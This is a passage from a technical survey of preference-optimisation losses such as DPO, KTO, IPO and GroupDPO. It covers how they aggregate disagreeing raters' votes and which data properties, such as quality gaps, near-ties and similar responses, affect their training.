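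In this picture, the chosen response corresponds to the data and the rejected response to the noise. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that any reasonable language model can already tell real text from noise, and so trains its model to do this better than a reference model does. In DPO, the rejected response is usually fluent and on topic, so the model has to learn subtler differences.

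Chen and colleagues also derive a loss called noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which trains the model to classify each response separately as coming from the ideal policy or the reference model. The loss therefore depends on the absolute size of each implicit reward. In the worked example, NCA gives result A a loss of 1.18 and result B a loss of 1.31, whereas DPO gives both the same loss. In their experiments, NCA prevented the chosen response's probability from falling.

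### KTO: judging one response at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes DPO's need for paired responses. Many services record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, and few ask users to compare two. Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the rejected response serves as that point. KTO replaces it with a baseline z, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. In practice, KTO estimates z from the other examples in the batch.

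*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for each response as w(1 − h). The weight w can differ between good and bad responses, which helps when one kind is much rarer. Here ℓ is log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], z is a baseline, and h is σ(β(ℓ − z)) for a good response and σ(β(z − ℓ)) for a bad one. Training therefore pushes ℓ above the baseline for good responses and below it for bad ones, without needing the responses to be paired.

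Suppose that z is 1, β is 0.1 and w is 1. The good response has ℓ = 2 and a loss of 0.48 in result A, and ℓ = −5 and a loss of 0.65 in result B. At the same baseline, KTO therefore penalises this fall in ℓ, whereas DPO does not. KTO also has a weakness, because σ is flat at both ends. A good response whose ℓ is 50 below the baseline gets under 3% of the gradient it would get at the baseline, whereas DPO's gradient is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This protects a model trained with KTO from some mislabelled examples, but may also stop it from learning difficult ones.

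Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. These results support using KTO when one kind of example is scarce, but they do not show that it works with good examples alone. If a group never marks anything as bad, KTO can only raise the probability of the responses in the dataset, which is close to imitation.

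### From pairs to sets of responses

Developers often sample and score several responses to a prompt, then keep one good and one bad response for DPO. Chen and colleagues' InfoNCA uses the whole set and its scores. Both losses train the model to identify which response came from the ideal policy, but InfoNCA can compare any number of responses. It reduces to DPO when there are two responses and the scores record only which is better.

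Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, a paper from April, compare several losses of this type. The "group" in the name is a set of responses to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people. Each set has a good part and a bad part, with no ranking inside either. The losses combine the implicit rewards in different ways:

- All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over every combination of a good response and a bad one.
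- Margin applies the DPO loss once, to the difference between the two parts' average rewards.
- Softmax compares each good response with all the bad ones together, giving most weight to the bad response with the highest reward.
- Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) exponentiates every reward and raises the good responses' share of the total.

The obstacle is memory, because computing a gradient means storing the network's intermediate values for each response. Each response's gradient also depends on the rewards of the others, so a direct implementation stores the values for the whole set at once. In the main experiments, these values exceeded GPU memory.

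GroupDPO avoids this by running the model twice. The first run computes every implicit reward without storing intermediate values, then calculates a coefficient for each response that measures how much the set's loss would change per small change in that response's reward. The second run treats these coefficients as constants and computes gradients one response at a time. For a single pair with a margin of 1, the coefficients are −0.27 for the preferred response and 0.27 for the other, and their size is the same σ term that scales DPO's gradient. The gradients add up to the gradient of the original loss, and GroupDPO recalculates the coefficients at every step. Splitting a set of eight good and eight bad responses into 64 pairs would also save memory, but training would process 128 responses instead of 16.

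Leng and colleagues report that sets consistently beat single pairs, but their figures are more mixed. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, or 13 for the Gemma model.

| Model | DPO, random pair | DPO, best against worst | Losses on sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 to 32.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 48.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 to 52.0 |
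| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 to 59.6 |

On the smallest model, training on sets of responses did no better than training on a random pair. On the two larger models, training on just the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest gave more than half of the best set-level gain. The choice of pair thus explains much of the sets' advantage, and the four set-level losses differ little.

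All the results in the table include an extra imitation term on good responses. Without it, the Margin loss on the Gemma model finished training at 8.6 instead of 29.7, with β at 2 in both cases. In training curves for the 7-billion-parameter model, the implicit reward of good responses fell sharply under all four losses when the term was removed, which may explain the gap. This fall, known as likelihood displacement, can therefore be severe when a loss contrasts whole sets of responses.

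For a community, a forum thread with a dozen rated comments is already such a set. Leng and colleagues saw most of the benefit with eight responses and little more with 16. But their benchmarks mostly have correct answers, so the gains might not carry over to a community's tastes.

### Comparing the losses under equal tuning

The choice of settings can easily bias a comparison between losses. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a learning rate for ORPO that is ten times the one for DPO, SimPO and KTO. Using one rate for all four could put some of them at a disadvantage.

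Gorbatovski and colleagues controlled for this by training the same SFT model on the same preference pairs with eight different losses, and searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. They added a β to ORPO and moved its imitation term into a separate SFT stage. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts where an LLM judges the responses, were 19.0% for DPO, 19.1% for IPO, 20.9% for ORPO and 21.5% for SimPO, compared with 2.6% for SFT alone. The uncertainty for the four losses was about two points either way, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

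The gap was larger between these pairwise losses and four pointwise ones, which score each response without regard to its partner. The pointwise losses, including NCA, achieved between 13.5% and 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all the responses to a prompt together, which does not improve their order. The pairwise losses had no such advantage on summaries of Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, where seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons and a pointwise loss came first.

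The evidence for NCA is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it beat DPO at mathematics and coding, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses did as well as or better than pointwise ones in mathematics tests on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Preventing the chosen response's probability from falling evidently does not guarantee a better model.

The same experiments weaken the main argument for ORPO, which is that it needs only one training stage. Trained that way, it won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for response length. With a separate SFT stage and without its imitation term, it won 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

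Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge marks answers out of ten, Chen and colleagues report scores of 7.45 for IPO, 7.34 for DPO and 7.12 for KTO, against 6.45 for the SFT model. This ranking differs from Ethayarajh and colleagues' results, but the gaps are small. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that DPO did at least as well as SLiC at every model size they tried, though its advantage was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

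For a small group, the form of the data probably matters more than the choice among pairwise losses. Ease of tuning matters too, because pairs held back to choose settings can't be used for training. *SimPER* (2025) counts one loss setting each to tune for DPO and IPO, and two for SimPO. None of these comparisons used a model trained for a particular group of people, so the suitability judgements below are inferred from the mathematics and from results on general data.

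| Loss | Data needed | Reference model | Known failure | With few pairs | With only thumbs-up records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Margins grow without limit on one-sided pairs; chosen responses can lose probability | Workable, with early stopping | Unsuitable |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Can stop while the policy still favours the rejected response | Promising when each pair has only one or two votes | Unsuitable |
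| SimPO | Pairs | No | Has no explicit restraint on drift | Riskier, with two settings to tune | Unsuitable |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Imitation can swamp the contrast | Possible, but a separate SFT stage works better | Only its imitation term applies |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Gives little push to badly misjudged responses | Useful if single ratings can supplement the pairs | Close to imitation; needs some thumbs-down records for contrast |
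| GroupDPO's set-level losses | Several good and bad responses per prompt | Yes | Can collapse without an imitation term | Useful if each prompt has many rated responses | Unsuitable without bad responses |

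## Theory: what one model learns when groups disagree

None of these losses uses the rater's identity. When two groups disagree, their votes on a pair merge into a single percentage, and training fits the model to that percentage.

Suppose raters compare two responses, y1 and y2. Group A makes up 60% of the raters, and its members choose y1 with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 40%, who choose y1 with probability 0.2. If everyone votes equally often, y1 wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons.

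If 62% of raters prefer y1 to y2, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y1 against y2 by exp(0.49/β). Suppose these are the only two responses and the reference model is equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the odds become 1.63 and the trained model writes y1 62% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 4.9, the odds become 134, and the model writes y1 99.3% of the time.

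| Training pairs | Votes for y1 | Reward difference | y1 written, β = 1 | y1 written, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 99.3% |
| A only | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | almost 100% |
| B only | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | 0.0001% |

With β at 0.1, a model trained on B alone would write y1 about once in a million responses. The pooled model writes y2, the response members of B usually prefer, only 0.7% of the time. Its margin is −0.49 on every pair where a rater chose y2, so it wrongly ranks y2 below y1 for B. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO training on conflicting preferences, where the margins favoured the majority's choices over the minority's.

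If one model has to serve everybody, y1 may still be the right choice. The average of the two groups' reward differences, weighted by size, is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.76, which also favours y1.

### How votes lose the strength of a preference

If B's members choose y1 with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, their reward difference more than triples in size, from −1.39 to −4.60. The weighted average becomes 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60 = −0.52, so y2 now has the higher average reward. But y1's share of the pooled vote falls only to 0.54 + 0.004 = 54.4%, so DPO still favours y1. With β at 0.1, the DPO policy produces y1 85% of the time, whereas the policy that is optimal for the average reward would produce it 0.6% of the time.

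Once B's members almost always choose y2, a stronger preference can hardly change their votes, because they can't choose it more than 100% of the time. Even if they never chose y1, y1 would still win 54% of the pooled comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, but a minority badly need the grant. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2, even though four in five users would prefer an answer without it.

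Collecting more votes would not help. If every rater in both groups chose y1 54.4% of the time, the dataset would look the same as before, but the average reward would favour y1 by 0.18. No algorithm can use anonymous comparisons to distinguish between these two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for raters who always choose the response they value more, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends it to raters whose choices are partly random.

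The average reward may not be the right target, because it treats a unit of reward as equal across people. A rater who picks y2 99% of the time may care a great deal or may just find the difference easy to see. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

With only two responses, the pooled model gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. With more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores produce this ranking if the dataset compares all pairs equally often, votes are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

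At the best fit, the total wins that the scores predict for a response across all its opponents must equal the wins it actually had. A higher score predicts more wins against the same opponents, so the response with more wins gets the higher score.

In the next example, B's probability of choosing y1 over y2 is again 0.2, and there is a third response, y3. The percentages below fit a Bradley–Terry model within each group.

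| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 beats y2 | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| y1 beats y3 | 75% | 14% | 50.7% |
| y3 beats y2 | 75% | 60% | 69% |

A majority prefers y1 to each of the other responses, but the learned reward is highest for y3. This is because y3 has a higher average win rate (59.1%, compared with 56.4% for y1), as it beats y2 by a larger margin than y1 does. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of preference learning, which can rank another response above one that wins every head-to-head vote. The result here is defensible, since y3's average reward is also slightly higher than y1's, by 0.06.

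The ranking also depends on which responses the dataset happens to include, which is harder to defend. If y2 makes up less than about 9% of the responses drawn for comparison, y1 overtakes y3, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests how often this could happen with real opinions, using rewards estimated from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer on 136.

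The same work shows that a Borda count can promote mediocre responses. In its example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. If the types are equally common, long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1. Medium summaries nevertheless have the highest Borda count, and DPO ranks them highest.

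Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's members chose y2 over y3 half the time, instead of at their true rate of 25%, y3's average win rate would drop to 52% and y1, their favourite, would come first. Switching to the IPO loss would not fix these problems, because its objective is the Borda count itself.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda counts and average utility rank responses the same way if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. In the Pell Grant example the distribution is not the same for every response, because opinions on the grant vary far more than opinions on other content.

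### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y1 over y2 with probability σ(s(u1 − u2)), where a larger s means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the least favourable population and with unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that average utility in that population could have been twice as high.

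If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

Suppose people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Then s is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

An example shows where this number comes from. In a group of 44 people, one gets a utility of 1 from response *a* and nothing from any other. The remaining 43 get 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from *a*. The first person votes for *a* 99% of the time, 49 points above an even split. Each of the others votes against it 51.1% of the time, only 1.1 points above an even split, so the votes cancel and every comparison comes out at 50:50. But *a* gives the group a total utility of 1, about 2.3 times the 0.43 from any other response. When there are many other responses, a method that cannot identify *a* will almost always choose one of them.

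Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves this bound. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, without using scores. RLHF and DPO do worse. The analysis treats these two methods as equivalent because it assumes that the policy can express any distribution over responses.

| Method | Worst case with no limit on drift from the reference model | Worst case with a KL limit |
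|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 at s = 4.6 | 2.34 at s = 4.6 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34 and at most 5.5 at s = 4.6 | Can grow exponentially with s; has no upper bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential case involves three responses. Most people love c, but the reference model almost never writes it, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from writing it much more often. That leaves a, which the majority mildly likes, and b, which a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c. In those comparisons, b wins slightly more often than a because its few supporters reliably choose it, so b gets the higher score. RLHF then chooses b, even though a has a far higher average utility.

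That example requires pairs drawn from a distribution very different from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the reference model writes the responses that people compare. Nash learning's better worst case also doesn't guarantee a better result every time. In the example with y3, unconstrained Nash learning would choose y1, which wins both its votes but has the slightly lower average reward.

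### Preference collapse

The jump from 62% of votes to 99.3% of responses is a different problem from the loss of preference strength. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a reward model that accurately reflects a 51:49 split leads to a policy that produces the 51% response every time. With the penalty, and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the policy would produce that response 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

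Raising β to 1 restores the raters' proportions only if the reference model gives y1 and y2 equal probability, because training adds the reward difference divided by β to the reference model's log-odds. Suppose the reference model is 99 times as likely to write y2 as y1, which gives y1 a log-odds of −4.60. With β at 1, the total is 0.49 − 4.60 = −4.11, and the policy writes y1 1.6% of the time, although y1 received 62% of the votes. A β of about 0.096 would produce 62% for this pair, but other pairs would need other values.

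Lopsided reference models appear to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model very often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Differences in response length may explain why the reference models were so lopsided. The experiments used PPO, but DPO has the same optimal policy and so the same bias.

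Users may not want a model that matches the votes. With β at 0.1, the pooled model almost always gives the response A prefers, so people get the response their group usually prefers 60% of the time. If the model gives y1 62% of the time instead, that figure falls to 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 52%, because A loses more than B gains. Separate models with β at 0.1 would bring it close to 100%. Proportional output makes most sense when people use a model to learn the range of opinion, and less when each of them wants one good answer.

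### Which faults belong to DPO

RLHF also loses strength of preference, produces Borda rankings and has a minimum distortion of 2.34, because all three result from pooling anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooling made reward models worse, in a study that did not use DPO. In HH-RLHF, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, so the instructions divide the data much as group membership would. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a reward model trained on the harmlessness votes gave the harmful answer the higher score 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets. The combined model also predicted helpfulness votes less accurately than a model trained on those votes alone, at 68.2% against 72.6%.

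Preference collapse comes from the reward objective and the KL penalty, which RLHF also uses. It can affect a model trained on one group as easily as one trained on pooled data.

DPO has a disadvantage compared with RLHF when a developer knows who cast each vote. An RLHF developer can train one reward model per group and average the scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a loss applied directly to the policy can reach the same result if every type of user votes on every pair, but this loss learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. In the two-group example, one rater from A and one from B both choose y1 18% of the time and both choose y2 8% of the time. The odds among these agreements are 18/8 = 2.25, and their logarithm, 0.81, is the sum of the two groups' reward differences. The loss gets this sum right but ignores the other 74% of pairs. The paper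 proves that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use the pairs with disagreements and still be sure of finding the best policy. A developer can instead relabel the pairs with the averaged reward models and then run DPO, but this requires training the reward models that DPO was meant to avoid.

An experiment with Llama-3-8B suggests that this may not be DPO's main difficulty. The researchers simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With anonymous votes, a reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in line with the average reward, and DPO's implicit reward ranked 67.4% correctly. Training on unanimous votes raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gap of about 22 points between the two methods was much larger than the 4.3-point gain from knowing the types. That gain may also be overstated, because the researchers redrew the simulated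 votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard data.

### Disagreement inside a group

Training a separate model for B solves B's problem only if its members agree. The 20% of B's votes that go to y1 could come from two factions, with four-fifths of B choosing y1 with probability 0.05 and one-fifth choosing it with probability 0.8 (0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20). B's model, with β at 0.1, still writes y1 once in a million responses. The smaller faction, 8% of all raters, got its preferred response 99.3% of the time from the pooled model but almost never gets it from B's model.

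Training a separate model for each group still helps on average. The pooled model nearly always writes y1, so members of B's larger faction, who make up 32% of all raters, each lose 2.94 in reward, or 0.94 averaged over everyone. If A's members all agree, then with separate models only B's smaller faction loses, by 1.39 each, or 0.11 averaged over everyone. B's model still averages over members who disagree, but the overall loss is smaller and falls on different people.

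Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) generalise this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, the minimum distortion of Gölz and colleagues applies in full within each group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion can approach 1. Between these extremes, the guarantee weakens as the gap grows between what members would get from their individual favourites and what they get from the best single policy for the group. Part of that gap comes from disagreement within the group, and the rest comes from the KL limit, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

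They also simulated votes from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and compared policies for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and parents. Nash learning on the pooled votes had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst. Serving the coffees at random, with no training, did better, at 1.12. A policy that took group membership into account lowered this to 1.08. The researchers picked some groups because their tastes differed from the average, so arbitrary groups would probably gain less.

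Splitting groups into smaller ones reduces the disagreement within each but soon leaves too little data per group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K combinations of membership. Ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 combinations, and 28,000 pairs spread evenly across them would leave about 27 for each.

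## Data experiments: what the contrast between two responses contributes

A model trained with DPO might improve because the chosen responses are good, because it learns to avoid the rejected ones, or because the difference between them points in a useful direction. Which explanation is right affects what data a small community has to collect. If the chosen responses must be excellent, the community needs expert writers, but if a clear difference is enough, members can choose between ordinary replies.

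### Learning from pairs weaker than the model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether a model can learn from pairs in which neither response is as good as its own. They started with UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from many language models. They removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, once with DPO on the pairs and once with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

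| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The SFT control shows that the chosen responses were poor examples for these models. Imitating them lowered the larger model's score by nearly 8 points, but DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it by 0.6 points.

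A simpler experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per response before training, and SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it at 6.1. The original pairs trained the model to write more headings but set no upper limit. Similarly, if a forum's chosen responses have three citations and its rejected ones have two, DPO could produce a model that cites a book in every sentence.

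Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, a family of models with publicly available training data and methods. Tülu 3's developers had strong models write the responses for DPO and OpenAI's GPT-4o score them. Training on this data raised the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Geng and colleagues kept the same starting model and prompts, but always used a response from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen one and a response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected one. This raised the average to 63.4, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's.

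Qwen 2.5 3B scores twice as high as the Tülu SFT model on MATH, a set of competition problems, so some of the chosen responses were probably good examples to imitate. Pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models give clearer evidence of what the contrast contributes. Those models score only 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet training on their pairs raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

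Geng and colleagues prove that a similar effect can occur in a simple classifier, whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. The cosines of the angles between their weights and the ideal weights are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves its weights along the difference between the teachers' weights. The part of this movement in the ideal direction is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors push the student in other directions, but in high dimensions these rarely reinforce the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student if training stops before the student fits the teachers'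 errors.

### When the chosen response matters more

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion with the same Tülu SFT model. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied one side of the pair at a time. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
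|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the rejected response from worst to second best lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, while worsening the chosen response from best to second worst lowered it by 10.7. Changing the chosen response also changes the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7.

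SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, so on this benchmark imitating good responses accounts for nearly all of DPO's gain. But DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses beat SFT by 3 to 5 points on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness.

The two papers mostly cover different cases. Pan and colleagues' best responses were evidently good enough to imitate, whereas Geng and colleagues deliberately used responses that made a model worse when it imitated them. Their results also overlap. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, even pairs of the two worst responses doubled the win rate. Geng and colleagues found that performance rose with the quality gap only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues' gaps may have exceeded that threshold, though they used a different scale.

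Findings still conflict on the value of chosen responses that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that improving them further added little to the average over 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw large gains. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference. Improving the chosen responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which measures which response a judge prefers, by 7.1 and 8.7 points, but raised scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by only 2.8 and 0.7. Tests of a group's taste are more like AlpacaEval 2 than GSM8K, so a community that can get excellent examples should probably still use them.

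### Why near-ties can do harm

About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than one point apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) divided the dataset into three levels by the gap between scores and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

Unreliable labels are probably part of the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.2 means that people prefer the better response only 55% of the time, so a label based on a single vote is wrong in 45% of cases. At the start of training, DPO gives such a pair as much weight as a clear one. Pang and colleagues place more emphasis on the similarity of the two responses, which can lead training to make both less likely.

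The proposed remedy, MixDPO, first trains the model with DPO on pairs ordered from the widest gap between the two responses to the narrowest. For the 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs with a gap below 0.5, it switches to SFT on the chosen responses. If both responses in a near-tie are good, imitating either does little harm, whereas DPO would make a good response less likely.

With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO, but it did worse on ArenaHard, at 16.6% against 20.4%. Another team had released the DPO model, so differences in training settings may have affected the comparison. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. For group data, the result supports treating near-ties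 separately, but the right cut-off will depend on the rating scale and the group.

### How similar responses displace the chosen one

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced likelihood displacement with a single prompt and responses of one token each. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point in training. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

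DPO can make a chosen token less likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector by the token's own. In a toy version with one dimension and three tokens, let "Yes" have the value 2, "No" −2 and "Never" −3. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's value minus the rejected one's. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, this is −2 − (−3) = 1, which is towards "Yes", because "No" is less negative than "Never". If the hidden embedding moves from −0.5 to 0.5, "No" overtakes "Never" as intended, but the probability of "No" falls from 36% to 11%, while that of "Yes" rises from 5% to 82%.

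Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the largest gains in probability went to other forms of the word, such as lower-case "yes". The risk is greater when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. A model trained for a forum with strict rules may face a similar risk.

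For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is *a*·*b* − *a*·*a*, where *a* is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and *b* is the sum along the rejected one. A higher score means the responses are more similar in the way that causes displacement. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. The chosen responses' log-probability rose in sets with low scores and fell in sets with higher scores, with larger falls as the score increased. Edit distance, which measures how much of one text must change to produce the other, did not predict the falls.

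The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two responses to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as preferable to harmful answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Both models became more likely to give harmful answers, even though no pair favoured a harmful answer over a refusal.

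Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Both responses were much better than the Tülu model's own, but training lowered the probability of both and made the model worse than before. Making the chosen response better than the rejected one is therefore not enough to improve the model if the rejected one is also good.

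### How unlikely rejected responses squeeze the rest

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe another way the chosen response can lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. A model turns its raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that sum to one. Pushing one token's probability down lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most. The table shows a worked example with four tokens and one large training step.

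| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and gives even more probability to A. If C belongs to a response that the group likes, its probability falls even though the group never rejected it. Pushing down A instead spreads probability among the other tokens.

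At the first token where two responses differ, DPO's upward push on the chosen token cancels the indirect changes in the scores caused by pushing down the rejected one. The cancellation is no longer exact after that, because the responses continue from different text. The risk of unintended changes is greatest when the rejected response comes from another model or a person and contains words the model would rarely write, which is one argument for using responses sampled from the model itself. Ren and Sutherland found that every response they tracked became less likely during DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same decline for computer code, where both responses lost probability under DPO but the chosen one stayed stable under SFT.

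This complicates the advice to prefer wide gaps. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model is already unlikely to write. For example, a forum reply full of typing errors would make a wide gap, but a fluent model would rarely write one. A better rejected response is one that the model might write but the group would dislike.

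### Filters and changes to the loss

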